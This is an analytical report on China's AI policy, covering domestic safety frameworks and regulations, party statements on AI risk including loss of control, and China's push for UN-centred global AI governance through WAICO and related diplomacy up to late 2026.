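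Party texts on AI use more than one of these meanings. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee on economic and social reform, called for a system of AI safety supervision. It did so in a passage on public safety, alongside cybersecurity, and called for better management of generative AI in a separate passage on governing the internet. In April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's senior leadership. He said the technology brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. Four months later the State Council repeated much of this list in AI Plus and named the dangers as opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms.

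In a September 2026 essay, the minister Chen Yixin listed six main risks of AI, including one to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). As Cowhig explains, AI can now produce convincing, apparently human messages so cheaply that an opponent could use them on an industrial scale to undermine the party's rule. Democracies also worry about automated propaganda, but Chen's concern includes protecting one party's hold on power.

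Chinese officials also list loss of human control over AI as a risk. The first version of the framework, from September 2024, covered risks within AI systems and risks from their use. The risks from use included false news, foreign political interference, and the more distant possibility that AI might try to take control from people. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a category for wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and ethical problems, and set out principles for trustworthy AI, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained in an interview with China Central Television. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) gives excerpts in English.

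On 14 September 2026, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The CAC guided the work and its research bodies helped draft the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version adds a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, and one of its five principles is about preventing loss of control. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace and that its speed and direction may exceed what people can foresee or control. The framework also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority."

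### Do these statements bind developers?

Analysts disagree about how seriously to take such warnings. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, also writing in the DigiChina collection, noted that Xi's July 2026 speech contained his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. She was unsure whether he meant this as Western safety researchers do, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thought that the leadership had begun to take the safety of the underlying models more seriously as Chinese systems approached the best American ones. She left open whether action would follow, and called China's existing requirements for those models modest. Schaefer expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

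There is some evidence that China is preparing for AI risks. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities have started building a safety benchmark for large models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found policymakers working on some of the risks that researchers at the American company Anthropic had raised. The newest models' hacking ability may have persuaded Beijing more than arguments about superintelligence did, which would fit AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026).

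Wen said that the framework was "not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. This gives it some force in China, where AI companies depend on regulators' goodwill. In the Chinese version of the interview on 华侨网 (2026), the presenter added that the framework prohibits certain ways of downloading and using open models, and called these red lines. China Daily's English version mentions only better management of open-source safety.

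Companies have also made their own safety commitments. In July 2025, an industry alliance and several research institutes expanded an earlier version to cover risks from the most advanced AI, according to IT之家. A government-backed institute was to encourage compliance through disclosure and testing. Such commitments work best among a few well-known companies, but China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

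China's binding rules are strongest for AI services offered to the public. Under the interim rules of 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Those rules also ban content that threatens state power or the socialist system. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to monitoring AI's risks and strengthening supervision, but does not require models to pass any test.

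The 2023 rules do not apply to a developer that offers no service to the public in China. They may therefore not cover a company testing a powerful agent on its own computers, even though the company could lose control of the agent during those tests. Chinese law regulates what chatbots tell the public much more strictly than what advanced systems might do before release. A general AI law could close that gap, but at the August briefing Xin promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation.

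## What does China tell other governments about who should govern AI?

China tells other governments that states should govern AI together through the United Nations. It also says that developing countries need equal access to the technology and an equal say in its rules, and that no state should form exclusive blocs. Chinese diplomats have repeated these claims since 2022, mostly in nonbinding documents. In 2026 China also wrote them into a treaty founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body outside the UN system.

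### From an ethics paper to an action plan

In November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, China submitted a position paper on AI ethics to a meeting of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. China asked governments to reach an international agreement on AI ethics, with wide participation and respect for each country's own way of governing AI, but made no commitments itself in the paper.

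Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before. In the initiative, China opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and proposed discussing a new international institution within the UN. The initiative is one government's statement and has no legal force.

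China then took part of its programme to the UN General Assembly, which on 1 July 2024 adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution asking states to help developing countries build AI capacity. According to Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the resolution links AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. It passed by consensus, with American support, but is only a recommendation. China and Zambia now lead a group of about eighty countries and UN bodies that promotes AI capacity-building.

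Three days after the resolution, the World AI Conference (WAIC), held yearly in Shanghai, issued the Shanghai Declaration. It calls for a worldwide governance mechanism in which developing countries have more representation, but it is a voluntary conference statement, not a treaty. At the following year's conference, China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which is also voluntary. Its thirteen points cover safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and call on governments to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN roadmap.

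When Chinese officials call the UN the "main channel," they mean that governments should make the decisions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a different arrangement at the G7 summit in Évian in the summer of 2026, where AI executives joined the leaders' table. The UN's own Internet Governance Forum also gives companies and campaigners a place beside officials. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China prefers the state-led parts of the UN's digital work to forums like that one. His comments appear in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from CEIAS, a Slovak-based institute of Asian studies. China's approach gives Zambia the same formal standing as the United States, but it offers less to non-government groups such as newspapers and AI companies.

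### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Xi presented the idea to leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in South Korea on 1 November. He spoke of cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to a Fudan University centre's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit* (2025) reported that US President Donald Trump had met Xi and flown home before the summit.

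On 17 June 2026, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all parties to join the global AI cooperation body at the SCIO's launch of its global governance white paper. Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the planning ministry, told the same press conference that China rejected closed and exclusive development and technological monopolies, according to Zhao's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). CGTN (2026) presented the body as a response to the Global South's call for help in closing the digital divide.

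Wang signed the agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July, and 28 other states joined as founding members. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony. No country had formally announced its membership beforehand, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

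Xi opened WAIC the next day. Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that he asked how people could get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He also offered other countries access to AI. China would provide 5,000 training places over five years, develop AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and promote an AI weather-warning system called MAZU in 30 countries, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). The same day, the planning ministry and other departments issued a cooperation plan that also covers data, computing power and open-source communities, China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports.

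Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, the Fudan centre reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and another had signed by mid-August, bringing the total to 38. SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists the first 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). It places 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. By ordinary population figures, their share of the world's people is nearer 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

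The list includes no European Union member, and the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India are also missing. In September 2025 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The other absentees' motives are less clear. India competes with China for leadership of the developing world, and the EU has its own AI law, based on individual rights. Thailand's absence is more surprising, because its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference. Basu writes that many developing countries want to work with China, the EU and the United States at once. They have little reason to hurry, since any state can apparently join later.

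WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The council can admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC lists the organisation's priorities as training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. The RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Neither account describes a power to inspect AI developers or penalise members. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, wrote in August that little was known about how the organisation would work or who would pay for it.

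The agreement was very probably not yet in force in early December. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve it and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. A treaty with this many founders normally needs several ratifications before it takes effect.

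WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) points out. This is awkward for a government that wants the UN to lead. In July 2025 China and the other BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, adopted a declaration against fragmentation and duplication in AI governance. About three weeks later, Li proposed a new organisation. Beijing can reply that WAICO exists partly to support the UN, and Guterres seemed to agree. He called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The reply is convincing if WAICO mostly trains people. If it also writes standards, its members could arrive at the UN with positions they have already agreed, and Basu expects China to use it this way.

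### How the message changes with the audience

China has been willing to discuss catastrophic risks with Western governments. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, it joined the United States and the EU in declaring that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Its vice minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI. China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, it signed a broader statement on inclusive AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

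Around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its main function is to represent China in international discussions, including with other countries' AI safety institutes. Unlike the British and American institutes at the time, it did not appear to be set up to test models itself. China is therefore willing to discuss the most advanced AI outside the UN.

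The summits have since moved towards China's preferred subjects. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from the Fudan centre, Yao et al. (2026) say that the Paris summit and the February 2026 summit in New Delhi turned from safety to development, innovation and investment, and they attribute the change to Western governments playing down safety. The United States promoted its technology in New Delhi, where a White House adviser said he wanted the world to use American chips and models.

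At the UN Security Council, China has combined warnings about AI with complaints about American policy. In the council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said people must keep the technology under control. He also accused a developed country, which he did not name, of building exclusive clubs to preserve its technological dominance.

China can get its language into joint texts with friendlier governments. The BRICS declaration puts the UN at the centre of AI governance. In September 2025 the Tianjin Declaration of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group led by China and Russia, backed the UN's central coordinating role. India belongs to both groups but is not on WAICO's list, so a government can accept China's argument about the UN without joining China's organisation.

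The leaders who spoke in Shanghai in July made practical requests. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted developing countries to have better access to advanced models and computing power, and Thailand's, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted AI to help fight online fraud and human trafficking. Kazakhstan's president, Tokayev, offered to host a regional office of WAICO, Caixin Global reported.

China's talks with the United States have been narrower. At the two governments' first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised Chinese misuse of the technology and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. Xi and Biden issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima that November.

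After a state visit in September 2026, the American account of the outcomes used the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." When reporters asked about this on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology advanced, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, so the term implies a forecast of where the technology is going. The spokesperson neither accepted nor disputed this forecast, and in the reported remarks did not mention blocs, monopolies or the UN. China seems to soften its message when it wants to keep talking directly with Washington.

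Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it, but China and the United States did not. China's record on military AI suggests that it is reluctant to accept other countries' drafts, and this may be why it did not sign.

On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. China could help draft it and could easily welcome a UN process, but letting outsiders oversee Chinese developers would be a new commitment. China's response was not yet clear in early December.

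### Influence, access or both?

Critics think China is seeking influence over the rules. Basu argues that China wants global norms to reflect its own state-centred approach and increasingly believes it can control the UN. Caster describes a slower process, in which an organisation trains officials, coordinates research and sets technical standards until its methods become accepted practice. He thinks WAICO can do this without replacing any existing body, because its members can promote Chinese approaches elsewhere.

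Others pay more attention to markets. Blablová thinks Chinese norms may spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. The economist Alicia García Herrero, also writing for CEIAS, sees China's open models as a way to weaken American companies' pricing power, but doubts that Chinese developers will profit from it.

Yao et al. argue that China is responding to a real inequality. They write that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and models, while many developing countries face high costs and weak support for local languages. Guterres, who has no reason to favor Beijing on this point, gave a similar warning in Shanghai. China could be responding to this inequality and seeking influence at the same time, since a country can gain influence by supplying something that others need. The important questions are how much China supplies and on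 what terms.

So far the promised training is modest. Xi's 5,000 places come to 1,000 a year. If they all went to the other 37 founding members of WAICO, each would get about 27 a year, and the offer is open to developing countries more widely. The length of the courses also matters, since Yao et al. themselves say that effective cooperation should go beyond short-term training, equipment purchases and access to platforms, and leave countries able to develop AI on their own. At the June press conference Zhou described regular training programmes, but Zhao's report of it gives no figure for the number of people trained.

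WAICO has not published a budget to compare with these promises. Brazil, one of its members, plans to spend about $4 billion of its own money on AI over four years, so a small Chinese programme would change little there. It could matter more in Laos or Togo. Guterres has said the UN will propose a global fund for AI development. A large Chinese contribution to that fund would be good evidence for the access reading, because other governments would help decide how to spend it.

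Malaysia shows how access to Chinese AI can also bring Chinese influence. The Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models, and a national laboratory has adapted models from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. Yao et al. present this as an example of technological sovereignty. Malaysia can run and modify these models on its own machines, which gives it more control than renting a closed American system would, but it still depends on Chinese suppliers for the chips. Basu warns that a Chinese-made model might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest, wherever it runs. Developers can retrain an open model to remove some of this censorship if they have the skills and know what to look for.

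UN votes are weaker evidence of China's influence than they look. The 2024 resolution passed without a recorded vote. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States against. But European governments also voted in favour, so the result shows support for a UN process more than for Chinese leadership.

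The signatures in Shanghai are better evidence of support from developing countries. In May 2026 Basu wrote that these countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing, and two months later more than two dozen of them did. But signing required little of them, and by 10 November only China had ratified. The evidence would be stronger if WAICO's members voted with China on an AI question that divides the developing world, but the organisation is too new for that to have happened.
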